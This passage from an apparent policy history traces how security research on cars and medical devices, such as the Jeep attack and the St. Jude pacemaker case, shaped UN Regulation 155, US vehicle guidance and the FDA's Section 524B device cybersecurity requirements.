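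St. Jude called the Muddy Waters report false and misleading. Five days later, a University of Michigan team that included Kevin Fu, who had worked on the 2008 defibrillator study, challenged part of the evidence. Muddy Waters had presented error messages on a doctor's programmer as signs that an attack had crashed the implant. The Michigan team got the same messages from an undamaged implant because its leads were not connected to a heart. The team concluded that the evidence for the crash was inconclusive, but did not conclude that the implants were secure.

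St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and several individuals for defamation and other wrongs on 7 September. The suit concerned what the defendants had said about the implants and how they had profited, so an exemption for circumventing digital locks would not have helped them. In October they filed a report in which Bishop Fox, a security firm they had hired, said it had reproduced attacks from about three metres away. Bishop Fox was not a neutral party, but its tests were more direct evidence than the disputed error messages.

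The FDA confirmed the central problem on 9 January 2017, five days after Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude. Someone could alter a transmitter and use it to command an implant to drain its battery or deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. The agency knew of no patient harmed this way. St. Jude released an update that transmitters installed automatically if patients left them plugged in and connected.

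The implants themselves took longer to fix. In August 2017 the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 of Abbott's pacemakers in the United States, which required outside equipment to prove that it was authorised before sending commands. Patients had to visit a doctor for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely, or about 14 cases if every patient had it. The FDA therefore asked doctors to discuss with each patient whether to have the update. An update for Abbott's defibrillators followed in April 2018.

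The publicity probably made the repair faster. In an April 2017 warning letter to Abbott, the FDA wrote that a report St. Jude commissioned in 2014 had identified security risks, and that the company had not properly reflected them in its own assessments. St. Jude therefore had relevant warnings for more than two years before Muddy Waters published, and released the first repair less than five months afterwards. This timing also supports MedSec's doubts about reporting privately. But the FDA was investigating by then and Abbott was taking over St. Jude, so the fall in the share price may not have been the main reason for the faster repair. MedSec could also have gone to the FDA and then to the press without involving an investor.

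The way MedSec was paid damaged its credibility. A short seller gains from alarm whether or not anyone repairs the device, and has little reason to wait for a second laboratory to check weak evidence. For more than four months after patients heard that their implants were dangerous, they could do nothing about it except unplug the transmitter, which would have stopped their doctors from monitoring them at home. AdvaMed had accused researchers in 2015 of using public fear for personal profit, and MedSec gave device makers a real example to cite.

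## 2016 to 2026: a binding United Nations rule for cars and voluntary guidance in the United States

By 2016 some carmakers had opened channels for researchers' reports, but no government required carmakers to protect their cars against cyberattacks. Officials in Geneva had started discussing the subject in late 2015, in a group on automated driving. Their work led to UN Regulation No. 155 (UN R155), which WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted in June 2020. An NHTSA official helped lead the drafting, but the United States still relies on voluntary guidance for car cybersecurity.

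### Drafting inside the automated-driving group

In November 2015, four months after the Jeep recall, the Dutch vehicle authority, Germany and Japan submitted papers on security to WP.29's group on automated driving. The papers appear in *Information communication security related to automated driving* (2015) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents. Germany had already written a preliminary draft of guidelines for connected cars and cars with automated driving technology, according to the site's *Cybersecurity and data protection discussion paper*.

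Germany and Japan submitted a revised draft of the guideline in November 2016. OICA, the international association of carmakers, and the UK sent comments, and the group agreed on a compromise text within days. WP.29 adopted the guideline in March 2017 without objections. According to *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System* (2017), by UN official François Guichard, the guideline covered preventing fraudulent manipulation of a car, detecting cyberattacks and warning the driver, and securing software updates, and an independent auditor could verify compliance. The guideline was not binding because WP.29 put it in a resolution rather than a regulation.

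By then, WP.29 had started a task force on cybersecurity and over-the-air updates, which carmakers send to cars by radio. Its job was to write requirements that approval authorities could use. The first co-chairs were Darren Handley of the UK Department for Transport and Tetsuya Niikuni of Japan's vehicle safety laboratory. An NHTSA official later joined them. The secretary came from Hyundai and represented OICA.

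GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists what members submitted for the task force's first meeting in December 2016. NHTSA sent its new best practices, the UK sent a draft set of principles, and Japan proposed a way to organise the work. China and OICA commented on the task force's terms of reference.

### The table of threats

The task force started by listing risks. The UK supplied an initial list in February 2017, and OICA drafted a table later that month, according to the 2017 documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. Japan, the Netherlands, the UK and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA helped expand the table. The group agreed on it in May, then spent the rest of the year matching protections to threats.

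Nakao described the table that summer in *UNECE WP29/TFCS Regulation standards on threats analysis (cybersecurity) and OTA (software update)*. Each entry had a category of threat, an example of a weakness or attack method, and a protection against it. The examples in the category for misuse of a car's outside connections included infected media, corrupted apps and a device plugged into the diagnostic port.

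The final rule kept this layout and much of the wording, but it was weak on the important matter of securing messages inside the car. Koji Nakao's slides included a proposal that cars authenticate these messages, which would have addressed the old problem that a brake controller cannot tell who sent it a command. A summary in the same slides recommended only measures to detect malicious internal messages, and under the adopted rule, makers "should" consider such measures. Cost and time may explain the softer wording. People in the industry had told GAO that carmakers could not add message authentication to existing vehicles and had to design it in from the start.

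### The trial and the vote

The task force presented a draft regulation in September 2018. Under the draft, an authority would judge whether a carmaker had sound processes for managing security and had applied them to the vehicle. The draft did not specify technical solutions. Niikuni told the responsible working party that such a new approach probably needed a trial before adoption.

Carmakers with 70% of global sales took part in the trial in 2019, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Recommendation on Cyber Security* (2018), which reproduces the session reports. Handley reported that September that the draft had worked. The sessions also show which countries and industries shaped the text:

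- France suggested defining a vehicle type partly by its electronic architecture, and the final rule does so.
- Germany and the Netherlands wanted separate treatment of development, production and the years after production, and the final rule covers all three.
- The European Commission wanted clear criteria for passing and failing, because each country would have to accept the others' approvals.
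- FIGIEFA, which represents independent parts distributors, wanted makers to share access to vehicle data and functions. France worried about the security risks, and the final rule leaves access to other laws.

The Commission's request was hard to meet. In *WP２９における自動車セキュリティ基準の議論の現状* (Niikuni 新国, 2019), the Japanese co-chair explained that the rule contained no technical criteria, so the testing bodies' competence would have to make up for their absence. The final text requires authorities to have staff with the right skills and to describe their methods to one another at least 14 days before first using them to grant an approval, so that others can object to lenient methods.

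Members never agreed how long a carmaker must support a car. FIA, the motorists' federation, wanted the duties to last for the car's lifetime. OICA questioned whether the treaty behind the regulation could cover cars after production had ended, but UN staff pointed to emissions rules that already applied to cars in use. Spain worried that owners would have no guarantee for the car's whole life. Handley said national law would apply where the group could not agree. The final rule requires security processes until the last car of a type is off the road, but does not specify for how many years the maker must supply updates.

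The working party approved the draft in March 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity* (2020). WP.29 adopted it on 24 June, along with UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, and both took effect in January 2021. UNECE, the UN body that hosts WP.29, called them the first internationally harmonised and binding rules in the area.

### Whether researchers' findings shaped the rule

The timing suggests that the Jeep attack helped put security on WP.29's agenda, but the documents support other motives more strongly. The first drafts came from the automated-driving group and concerned automated and connected cars. UNECE's announcement of the vote mentioned hackers, but began with automation, connectivity and shared mobility. Guichard justified immediate action by asking what would happen if WannaCry, ransomware that had spread around the world in May 2017, affected transport.

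Software updates gave governments another reason to act. An authority approves a car as it is on the day of the test, but a later update can change its steering or brakes. Guichard compared a phone bought in 2012, which received about 30 updates before support ended in 2016, with cars whose electronics might have to last about 15 years. UNECE said the new rules provided a legal basis for over-the-air updates. Carmakers could therefore gain from regulation. Guichard also told them to expect simpler exports and less uncertainty about market access.

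The Jeep attack is the only past attack Niikuni described in his 2019 presentation. He set out its stages, from analysing the radio to sending false messages from outside. But his reasons for the rule were broader: cars now had electronically controlled steering and brakes, automated driving would depend on them, and more outside connections gave attackers more ways in.

The titles of the task force papers from 2016 and 2017 don't mention any particular attack, but a paper on threats may well discuss the Jeep without naming it in the title. One paper from June 2017 consisted of case studies. That February, the members had received *Cyber Security and Resilience of smart cars* (2016), a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, with a section on sample attacks.

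UN R155 does not name an attack either, but some of its examples are very close to what researchers had done, such as sending messages through an unprotected gateway between a car's networks or attacking through a device in the diagnostic port. Researchers probably supplied much of the knowledge behind the threat table, while automated driving and software updates gave governments the reason to turn it into a regulation. Governments might have written one without the Jeep attack, though perhaps later and with a vaguer list of threats.

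### What a carmaker must do

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UN R155; Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a manufacturer seeking type approval to hold a certificate for its cyber security management system, the company-wide processes it uses to find and treat security risks. The manufacturer must also get approval for each vehicle type.

To get the certificate, the carmaker has to show how it identifies risks, tests vehicles, manages its suppliers and responds to attacks and new vulnerabilities. The certificate lasts for up to three years. An authority can check the company at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. A company that loses its certificate can also lose the vehicle approvals that depend on it.

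For each vehicle type, the maker identifies the critical parts and assesses the risks to them, including risks from outside systems such as its own servers. It then adds protections and tests them. The vehicle must also be able to detect and prevent attacks and record enough data for someone to investigate them.

The approval authority, or a testing body acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle. It must refuse approval if the maker:

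- did not assess the risks exhaustively, or ignored any of the threats listed in the rule;
- did not protect the vehicle against the risks it had identified;
- did not secure any part of the vehicle set aside for aftermarket software or data;
- did not test its protections sufficiently before applying;
- did not give the authority enough information to judge the vehicle.

The authority mainly tests the risks that the maker's assessment rates as high, although it can test others. This keeps the work manageable, but a risk the maker has underestimated may also get less attention from the authority. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval body, the VCA, describes the work as an audit in which the VCA examines the company's management system and interviews the people involved.

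A maker's duties continue after sale. It must monitor its vehicles for attacks and vulnerabilities, and deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. If they do not, the authority can order a remedy. The authority can also withdraw the certificate if the maker's reporting or response is inadequate.

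Annex 5 lists threats in one part and, in the others, protections for the vehicle and for outside systems such as servers. In November 2019 Niikuni still described the specific security measures as guidance that makers would not have to follow. Under the adopted text, a maker must use every listed protection that is relevant to a risk it has identified, or find another if the listed one is not good enough. For vehicle types first approved before July 2024, it could also substitute another measure if the listed one was technically impossible.

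### The Jeep attack under the new rule

UN R155 did not apply to the 2014 Jeep, but most steps of the attack and two of the failures that left the car exposed now correspond to specific duties in the regulation.

| What happened with the Jeep | What UN R155 now requires |
|---|---|
| A service in the radio accepted connections from the mobile network without a password | Consider the risk of unnecessary open internet ports, and put security controls on systems with remote access |
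| Part of the navigation software ran any command it received | Take measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| The researchers installed their own software on a second chip, which did not check where it came from | Use secure update procedures, for updates made by radio or in the car |
| That chip connected the radio to the network with the brakes and steering | Consider ways around network separation, and follow best practice in system design |
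| Control units obeyed false versions of ordinary messages | Consider measures to detect malicious internal messages |
| Control units obeyed false diagnostic messages | Verify that diagnostic messages are authentic and unaltered |
| The vulnerable unit came from a supplier | Identify and manage risks from suppliers |
| The company knew of the open connection for 18 months before the recall | Deal with vulnerabilities in a reasonable time, and report on monitoring at least yearly |

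The last duty might have made the most difference. Under UN R155, Fiat Chrysler would have had to judge how serious the open connection was, and an authority could have asked why the repair was taking so long. The company could still have argued that 18 months was reasonable, because the rule sets no specific deadline.

The rule would also not guarantee that anyone found the flaws before sale. A carmaker could list open ports as a risk, test for them and miss one. The authority might miss it too when checking a sample, and the public would then have few ways to learn of it other than from outside researchers.

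### No role for outside researchers

UN R155 does not mention outside researchers. A carmaker must find out about vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to read researchers' reports, but it does not have to publish a contact address, reply to researchers or promise not to sue them. It also does not have to tell the public what it finds. Its annual reports go to the authority, which must also keep any trade secrets in the application confidential.

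Some of the required protections may make independent research harder. Annex 5 lists the extraction of software and secret keys from a vehicle as threats, and debug ports and developer passwords left in the product as weaknesses. Thieves can use these weaknesses, but researchers rely on them too. As makers close them off, researchers will depend more on the copyright exemptions and on the makers' cooperation.

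In January 2016, the US auto safety regulator NHTSA and 18 carmakers signed safety principles that included developing ways to work with cybersecurity researchers, according to GAO. The principles were non-binding statements of intent, but the UN rule has no equivalent provision on working with researchers.

### The ISO/SAE 21434 standard

UN R155 sets out what carmakers must achieve but gives little detail on how to organise the work. Many organise it using ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary engineering standard published in 2021. The standard describes how to identify what attackers might target in a vehicle and how they could reach it, and how to assess each attack's feasibility and potential harm. VCA considers the requirements of UN R155 a close match for the standard, and recommends the standard's section on dividing responsibilities between carmakers and suppliers. Only carmakers can obtain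 approval under UN R155, so they have to pass security requirements on to suppliers through contracts.

The standard's history also suggests that the industry had started to act before the Jeep attack. SAE, a professional body for vehicle engineers, had been working on security recommendations since 2012. German carmakers told GAO in July 2015 that they were developing a standard with ISO, the international standards organisation. SAE and ISO agreed that autumn to combine their efforts. The university attacks of 2010 and 2011 may have influenced this work, but GAO does not say what prompted it.

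UN R155 does not require compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 or a certificate of compliance. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know about.

### Europe, Japan, South Korea and China

In the European Union, the rule became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. Small-series manufacturers had two more years to meet each deadline. The 2024 deadline mattered most to carmakers with old designs, because they could no longer sell new cars of a type approved before the rule existed unless it met the requirements.

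Japan had prepared early. In April 2019 Niikuni's institute, which examines new models for the government, set up an office for security reviews. In May parliament changed the road vehicle law to require companies to get permission before sending out software changes that could affect a car's compliance with safety standards. Japan made UN R155 compulsory in stages, starting in July 2022 with new models that could receive updates over the air.

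South Korea began with a national guideline in 2020, as UNECE had announced. It then amended its vehicle law to require certified security management systems from August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on sale. South Korea is a useful comparison with the United States because carmakers in both countries certify their own vehicles. The European Union, Japan and South Korea together produced about 32 million vehicles in 2018, just over a third of the world total.

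China has not joined the 1958 Agreement, although it took part in the task force from the beginning. It wrote its own compulsory standard, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new models since January 2026. The standard covers many of the same topics as UN R155, but also sets technical requirements for the vehicle and describes how to test them. It is therefore closer to the pass and fail criteria that the European Commission had wanted, but may go out of date sooner.

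### Motorcycles and the amendments of 2026

In January 2019, the motorcycle makers' association asked for an exemption from the draft of UN R155. The original regulation largely granted it: the only light vehicles covered were four-wheeled ones with a high level of automation. An amendment in force since January 2025 extended the regulation to mopeds, motorcycles and other light vehicles that have at least one electronic control unit. For vehicle types first approved before July 2029, a maker that could not have followed the full process during development can instead show that it adequately considered security.

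In the spring of 2026 the task force discussed further changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The UK proposed letting authorities approve individual components as well as whole vehicles. Another proposal would exempt equipment with negligible security risk from further assessment. Draft guidance covered companies that convert finished vehicles, for instance by adding electrical systems.

France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK also wanted one authority to issue both a carmaker's management certificate and its vehicle approvals. At present, one country can certify the company while another approves its cars, which makes it less clear where the company must report. A UK paper had warned in April that the change would have huge consequences for carmakers that use several authorities.

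Some of the questions from 2019 were still open in May 2026, when Germany asked what legal basis the UN rules had for imposing duties after production ended, and what would happen to the safety of cars whose maker had closed. The UK raised a newer problem with automated taxis. The rule requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a taxi operator is a customer, and an attacker who broke into its systems could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles.

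### Bills and voluntary guidance in the United States

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Security and Privacy in Your Car (SPY Car) Act on the day WIRED published its article about the Jeep. It would have ordered NHTSA to write binding security standards. Carmakers would have had to separate critical systems from the rest, test for vulnerabilities, and equip cars to detect and stop attacks. The senators introduced new versions in 2017 and 2019, but Congress passed none of them. A House bill that would only have required a study of possible standards also failed.

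NHTSA could have proposed a standard without a new law. Congress had told it in 2012 to examine whether electronic systems in cars needed safety standards, and NHTSA asked the public for comments in 2014. Most of the 40 organisations and individuals that replied thought prescriptive rules might not work against a problem that kept changing. Half of the 32 industry figures GAO interviewed had similar doubts, while 13 thought voluntary standards would not be enough on their own.

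Some carmakers pointed out that the rules requiring a diagnostic port had already caused a problem by limiting how far they could restrict access through it.

These objections apply mainly to rules that prescribe a particular technology. NHTSA was also considering a standard for the process of developing electronic systems, which is closer to what UN R155 became. Such a standard would have been a new kind of rule for the agency, whose existing standards set measurable levels of performance. One expert told GAO that NHTSA would need an oversight body to check compliance, possibly with help from independent assessors.

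That was a bigger obstacle in the United States than in Europe, where authorities could add security to their existing reviews. South Korea's law suggests that a binding rule is possible under self-certification. But because of self-certification, Congress would probably have had to create a new form of oversight, and it did not pass even the simpler bills.

NHTSA also had little money for the subject, spending $0.9 million on vehicle cybersecurity research in the 2015 fiscal year. In July 2015, officials thought they were about three years from a final decision on whether to regulate, partly because they wanted to finish this research and see what voluntary standards could achieve.

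Without a rule, NHTSA had to decide case by case whether a flaw called for a recall. Several people in the industry told GAO that the agency had requested a recall for the Jeep but not for a similar attack on a General Motors car in 2011. NHTSA officials could not say why, because staff had since changed. They noted that the Jeep researchers planned to publish more detail, which could have helped criminals repeat the attack. This supports the researchers' view that publicity had made a difference, although the officials were suggesting a possible reason rather than reporting how the agency had decided.

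NHTSA issued its first cybersecurity best practices in October 2016 and revised them in 2022 as *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*. It said it made the update partly because of security issues that researchers had discovered. The new edition had 45 general and 25 technical recommendations, many of them relevant to the Jeep. For example, it advised carmakers to limit connections between wireless units and the systems that control braking and steering, and to check purchased software for known vulnerabilities. But the document "does not have the force and effect of law".

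The guidance is also less specific than the UN rule about who is responsible. NHTSA declined to suggest how carmakers and suppliers should divide their duties, and thought they could settle this by contract. It also declined to define "lifecycle" or "end-of-life", because a definition might seem to limit a maker's duty to report safety defects.

American officials asked in 2018 and 2019 for a version of the UN requirements that countries with self-certification could use, and in January 2022 the United States backed a set of recommendations on security and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2022). But the recommendations were not binding, and by June 2019 no country had offered to sponsor a regulation under the 1998 treaty, which the United States has joined.

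American buyers may still benefit from UN R155. North American carmakers took part in the trial, and a company that sells cars in Europe needs a certified management system there. Using the same processes and electronics everywhere would often be cheaper. However, the company has no duty to do so for a model it sells only in the United States, where NHTSA gives no approval that it could later withdraw.

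### The 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The US Commerce Department issued a binding rule on connected cars in January 2025, but it concerns who makes the technology. It bans the import and sale of passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software has a sufficient link to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A ban on connectivity hardware follows in model year 2030. From model year 2027, companies under Chinese or Russian ownership or control may not sell new connected cars containing such systems in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

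The department was concerned that a foreign government could use these systems to collect data about Americans or interfere with their cars. The rule rests on the same idea as the research of 2011 and 2015, that whoever controls a car's outside connection may be able to control the car. But it deals with suppliers who might misuse their access, not with mistakes that let strangers in, so a carmaker could comply fully and still sell a car with an open port and a radio that runs any command it receives.

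## 2016 to 2026: the FDA moves from recommendations to requirements set by Congress

Unlike NHTSA, the FDA could keep a product with poor security off the market, and from 2016 it pressed device makers harder to deal with vulnerabilities. But its cybersecurity guidance stayed voluntary until Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section took effect in March 2023, 15 years after researchers first attacked a defibrillator.

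### The 2016 guidance on devices already sold

On 28 December 2016 the FDA issued *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which added recommendations for devices already in use, however old. The FDA asked makers to consider how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability and how badly that could hurt a patient. Its scale for harm ran from negligible, such as temporary discomfort, to catastrophic, meaning death. The FDA did not count exposure of medical records as patient harm.

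Makers had more trouble estimating the chance of an attack. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a part will break, but there were hardly any past attacks to count. The FDA suggested instead scoring each vulnerability on factors such as whether an attacker has to be near the device and whether working attack code exists. A maker could also assume that an attack would happen.

The FDA then asked manufacturers to classify each risk as "controlled" if the remaining risk of patient harm was acceptably low, or "uncontrolled" if it was not. Two of the agency's examples involve the same flaw, an unused communication port left open. If another feature stops an attacker from installing software through the port, the risk is controlled and the manufacturer can close the port in a routine update. If nothing stops the attacker, the risk is uncontrolled and the manufacturer should fix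 the flaw as quickly as possible.

Makers generally did not have to report routine updates when they made them. They did have to report repairs of uncontrolled risks, under a binding regulation on corrections and removals. But the FDA said it did not intend to enforce that regulation if a maker met four conditions:

- it knew of no deaths or serious harm associated with the vulnerability;
- within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it told customers, identified temporary protections and planned a repair;
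- within 60 days, it tested and distributed the repair;
- it took an active part in a threat-sharing centre and sent that centre its notices to customers.

The FDA separately recommended that makers adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and acknowledge researchers' reports. Doing so was not one of the four conditions, so a company could avoid the reporting duty without giving researchers any way to contact it.

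The offer gave makers a practical reason to act within two months, which was fast for the industry. Its weakness was that each maker judged its own risks. If a maker wrongly decided that a risk was controlled, the FDA might learn of the vulnerability only from an annual report, and only makers of devices with premarket approval had to file those. St. Jude had already underrated a danger it had been warned about.

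### WannaCry, the task force and the Medtronic recall

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked files in hospitals around the world and demanded payment. According to a letter from the American Hospital Association (2022), the FBI reported that WannaCry was the first cyberattack it had seen disrupt medical devices by exploiting vulnerabilities in the devices themselves. Manufacturers had long pointed out that attacks on devices happened only in demonstrations. WannaCry weakened that argument, although it spread indiscriminately and did not involve someone taking control of a particular patient's pump.

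The Health Care Industry Cybersecurity Task Force, which Congress had ordered in 2015, reported a month later that the sector's cybersecurity was in critical condition. Its members included Joshua Corman, a founder of I Am The Cavalry. The task force recommended, among many other things, that makers supply a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a product. Such lists would have helped hospitals find which of their machines contained the software vulnerable to WannaCry.

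Meanwhile, patients were still using old Medtronic insulin pumps that accepted commands from strangers. Billy Rios and another researcher, Jonathan Butts, built a phone app that could control the pumps and showed it to FDA officials in June 2019. Medtronic recalled the pumps later that month, almost eight years after Jay Radcliffe's conference talk, and identified about 4,000 American patients who might be using them. The FDA knew of no one who had been harmed by an attacker.

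The recall showed that the FDA and a manufacturer could remove a vulnerable pump from use without a new law. But Medtronic could not adequately fix these pumps with a software update, so it had to offer patients different models. Only a design-stage requirement could prevent that problem, and the FDA had no explicit power to impose one.

### Why the FDA asked for explicit power

FDA reviewers could already question a device's security. A pump that a stranger can reprogram may not be safe, so security could be part of the agency's general test of safety and effectiveness. This argument was strongest for devices that needed premarket approval.

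The cybersecurity requirement was harder to apply under the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on sale. If the older device has no encryption, a new one without encryption may look equivalent. The FDA answers that the threats may have changed since it cleared the older device. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's current guidance on premarket submissions, gives the example of alarm software for a hospital nursing station. If the software lacks encryption needed against a newly identified threat, the agency may ask for more evidence, and would probably find the software not equivalent if that evidence was inadequate.

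A company could dispute that reasoning as long as no statute mentioned cybersecurity. The FDA also could not rely on its quality-system regulation, the binding rule behind its 2005 guidance, because the legal test for equivalence under 510(k) does not include compliance with that regulation.

In its budget request of March 2022, the agency told Congress that it lacked adequate authority to make manufacturers address cybersecurity, as reported by Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA’s legislative wish list includes device cybersecurity, a generic exclusivity fix*. It asked for "express authority" to require:

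- evidence in premarket submissions that a device is safe and effective from a cybersecurity standpoint;
- the same assurance for devices already on the market;
- devices that makers can update and patch in good time;
- a software bill of materials for users;
- public disclosure when a maker learns of a vulnerability.

The word "express" suggests that the FDA thought it already had some of this power and wanted to remove any doubt. That spring, Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said of a different proposal that "there's more comfort when certain things are baked into the statute".

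### The PATCH Act and the December spending law

Representatives Michael Burgess, a Republican, and Angie Craig, a Democrat, sponsored the Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care (PATCH) Act in the House, and Burgess introduced it on 15 March 2022. Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 31 March, according to Healthcare Innovation's *One Cyber Expert’s Remarks on The Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care* (2022).

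The FDA told a House hearing that the bill would help the agency. Hospitals also supported the bill because they had to protect and replace devices that makers did not repair. The American Hospital Association, with nearly 5,000 member organisations, said makers should be accountable for secure design and for updates. It also wanted a clause confirming that updating a device would not put its approval at risk. CHIME (2022), which represents hospital technology executives, wrote to the Senate in support. Richard Staynings, a security expert interviewed by Healthcare Innovation, welcomed the bill but wanted clearer definitions.

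The bill's supporters relied mainly on real attacks. In a press release reproduced by Vote Smart, *Representatives Burgess and Craig Legislation to PATCH U.S. Health Care System's Cyber* (2022), the House sponsors cited the number of ransomware attacks during the pandemic. The hospital association cited WannaCry and "scores" of later attacks from abroad. Ransomware therefore probably did more than researchers' demonstrations to persuade Congress to act in 2022. Researchers had more influence on the bill's contents, because they had spent years arguing for software updates, coordinated disclosure and component lists.

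The sponsors also had the chance to add their proposal to a bill that Congress could hardly avoid passing. Device makers pay fees that help fund FDA reviews, and the law authorising those fees was due to expire at the end of September. In June the House voted 392 to 28 for a bill that renewed the fees and included cybersecurity requirements. But the two chambers did not agree on wider changes to FDA law, so in September they renewed the fees in a temporary spending law that left out most of the additions, including cybersecurity. Congress later included the cybersecurity text in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, which President Biden signed on 29 December.

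House members voted on the whole package, so the 28 votes against it do not show who opposed the cybersecurity text. The text's removal in September does not show this either, because many unrelated provisions were removed too. The final law was narrower in several ways than the U.S. House of Representatives' *PATCH Act of 2022* (2022), which suggests that somebody objected to parts of that act, but the wording does not show who.

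| Subject | PATCH Act as introduced | Section 524B as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Devices covered | Those that include software or are intended to connect to the internet | Those that include software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats |
| Updates | Throughout the device's life | After sale, for no stated period |
| Software bill of materials | For the FDA and users | For the FDA |
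| Further requirements | The FDA could add some by order | The FDA must issue a regulation |
| Decisions under 510(k) | The FDA could find a device not equivalent because its cybersecurity information was inadequate | No explicit power to do this |
| Penalties | Any breach would be a prohibited act | Only a breach of the duty to have secure processes and supply updates is a prohibited act |

Most of these changes favoured manufacturers. The FDA also did not get the general power it had wanted over devices already on the market, or a requirement that manufacturers tell the public about every vulnerability.

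### Section 524B clause by clause

Subsection (a) applies to anyone who sends the FDA a premarket submission for a "cyber device" under 510(k), premarket approval or one of three less common routes. The submission must include whatever information the FDA requires to ensure that the device meets the requirements in subsection (b), according to the U.S. Code.

The first of those duties is to submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale "in a reasonable time". The plan must include "coordinated vulnerability disclosure and related procedures". Congress thus made coordinated disclosure, which researchers had promoted for years, a condition of sale. UN R155 has no equivalent requirement. The FDA interprets the US clause as potentially covering vulnerabilities that researchers or suppliers report, as well as those the maker finds. But the law does not require a company to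 let researchers publish by a particular date or to promise not to sue them.

Makers must also design, develop and maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". They must release updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and for critical vulnerabilities "that could cause uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible. The FDA explains that last phrase by referring to its 2016 guidance. Congress thus wrote the concept of uncontrolled risk into law without adopting the 30- and 60-day limits.

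The third duty is to give the FDA a software bill of materials that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The fourth is to comply with any further requirements the agency sets by regulation. The FDA says the other duties apply even if it issues no such regulation.

Which devices count as cyber devices under subsection (c) depends heavily on the meaning of "the ability to connect to the internet". The FDA interprets this to include devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a USB port, and even implants that communicate with a doctor's programmer through a magnetic field, whether or not the maker intended them to go online. The agency cites WannaCry as evidence that devices can end up connected anyway. Under this reading, the defibrillator that researchers attacked in 2008 would probably be a cyber device. A company might still challenge the FDA's interpretation, because a USB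 port used only for servicing is far from the ordinary meaning of an internet connection.

Subsection (d) lets the FDA exempt devices or types of devices if it publishes a list of them.

The duties do not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023, but they do apply to a device already on sale if its maker changes it enough to need a new submission. The FDA asks for less when a change is unlikely to affect security, such as a new sterilisation method, but the maker must still have a vulnerability plan and provide the list of components. For other old devices, the FDA has only its previous powers, which Congress said the new section did not reduce.

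### What the FDA can refuse

The FDA can refuse to accept an incomplete submission before reviewing its contents. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), a notice published the day after the law took effect, the FDA said it generally would not refuse a submission before 1 October 2023 only because it lacked the newly required cybersecurity information. Until then, it would work with makers to fill the gaps. From that date, it could refuse such submissions.

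This gives the agency a simple way to enforce the law, since it can easily see whether a file contains a disclosure plan and a component list. Judging their quality takes more expertise. Schwartz (2023), in *CDRH Recognizes 10-Year Anniversary of Cybersecurity Program and Continued Steps*, wrote that the FDA's device centre had more than doubled its cybersecurity staff in three years.

A complete 510(k) submission can still fail because the device is insecure. Congress did not include an explicit power to reject insecure devices under 510(k), but it preserved the FDA's authority over safety and effectiveness and said that this may include cybersecurity. The FDA considers this authority enough to find a device not equivalent, as in its nursing-station example. The FDA's argument is stronger than before 2022 because the statute now mentions cybersecurity, but it still relies on the agency's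 interpretation.

### What is required and what is recommended

In September 2023 the FDA replaced its 2014 guidance on premarket submissions with a version that covered all devices with cybersecurity risks, including some outside Section 524B. In June 2025 it added a section on who has to comply with the law and what to submit (FDA, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, 2025). After receiving comments on a draft, the agency added examples and clarified what makers should send when a change is unlikely to affect security.

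The February 2026 version changed much less. The FDA had just replaced its quality-system regulation with one based on the international standard ISO 13485, and it updated the guidance's references to match (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). The agency issued the revision under a procedure for minor changes (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management*, 2026).

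None of the three versions is binding. The statute and the guidance compare as follows:

| Subject | Section 524B requires | FDA guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found after sale | A plan that includes coordinated disclosure | Naming the staff responsible, monitoring sources such as researchers, and testing regularly |
| Secure design | Processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity | An analysis of possible attacks, diagrams of the whole system, specific protections and test reports |
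| Updates | A regular cycle, and faster action on critical vulnerabilities | Recording how long repairs take to develop and to reach devices |
| Deadlines for urgent repairs | As soon as possible | No more than 60 days, for makers that want relief from reporting |
| Software bill of materials | A list for the FDA | A machine-readable list, also available to users, with known vulnerabilities and the date when support for each component ends |

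The recommendations still matter because "reasonable assurance" is vague and FDA reviewers decide whether a maker has provided it. Reviewers have less influence once the device is on sale, so it matters more then whether a step is required or only recommended.

### How an insulin pump would go through the process

Suppose a company wants to sell a new insulin pump under 510(k). The pump receives readings from a glucose sensor over Bluetooth, takes commands from a phone app and gets software updates from the company's server. The steps in this example follow the FDA's current guidance.

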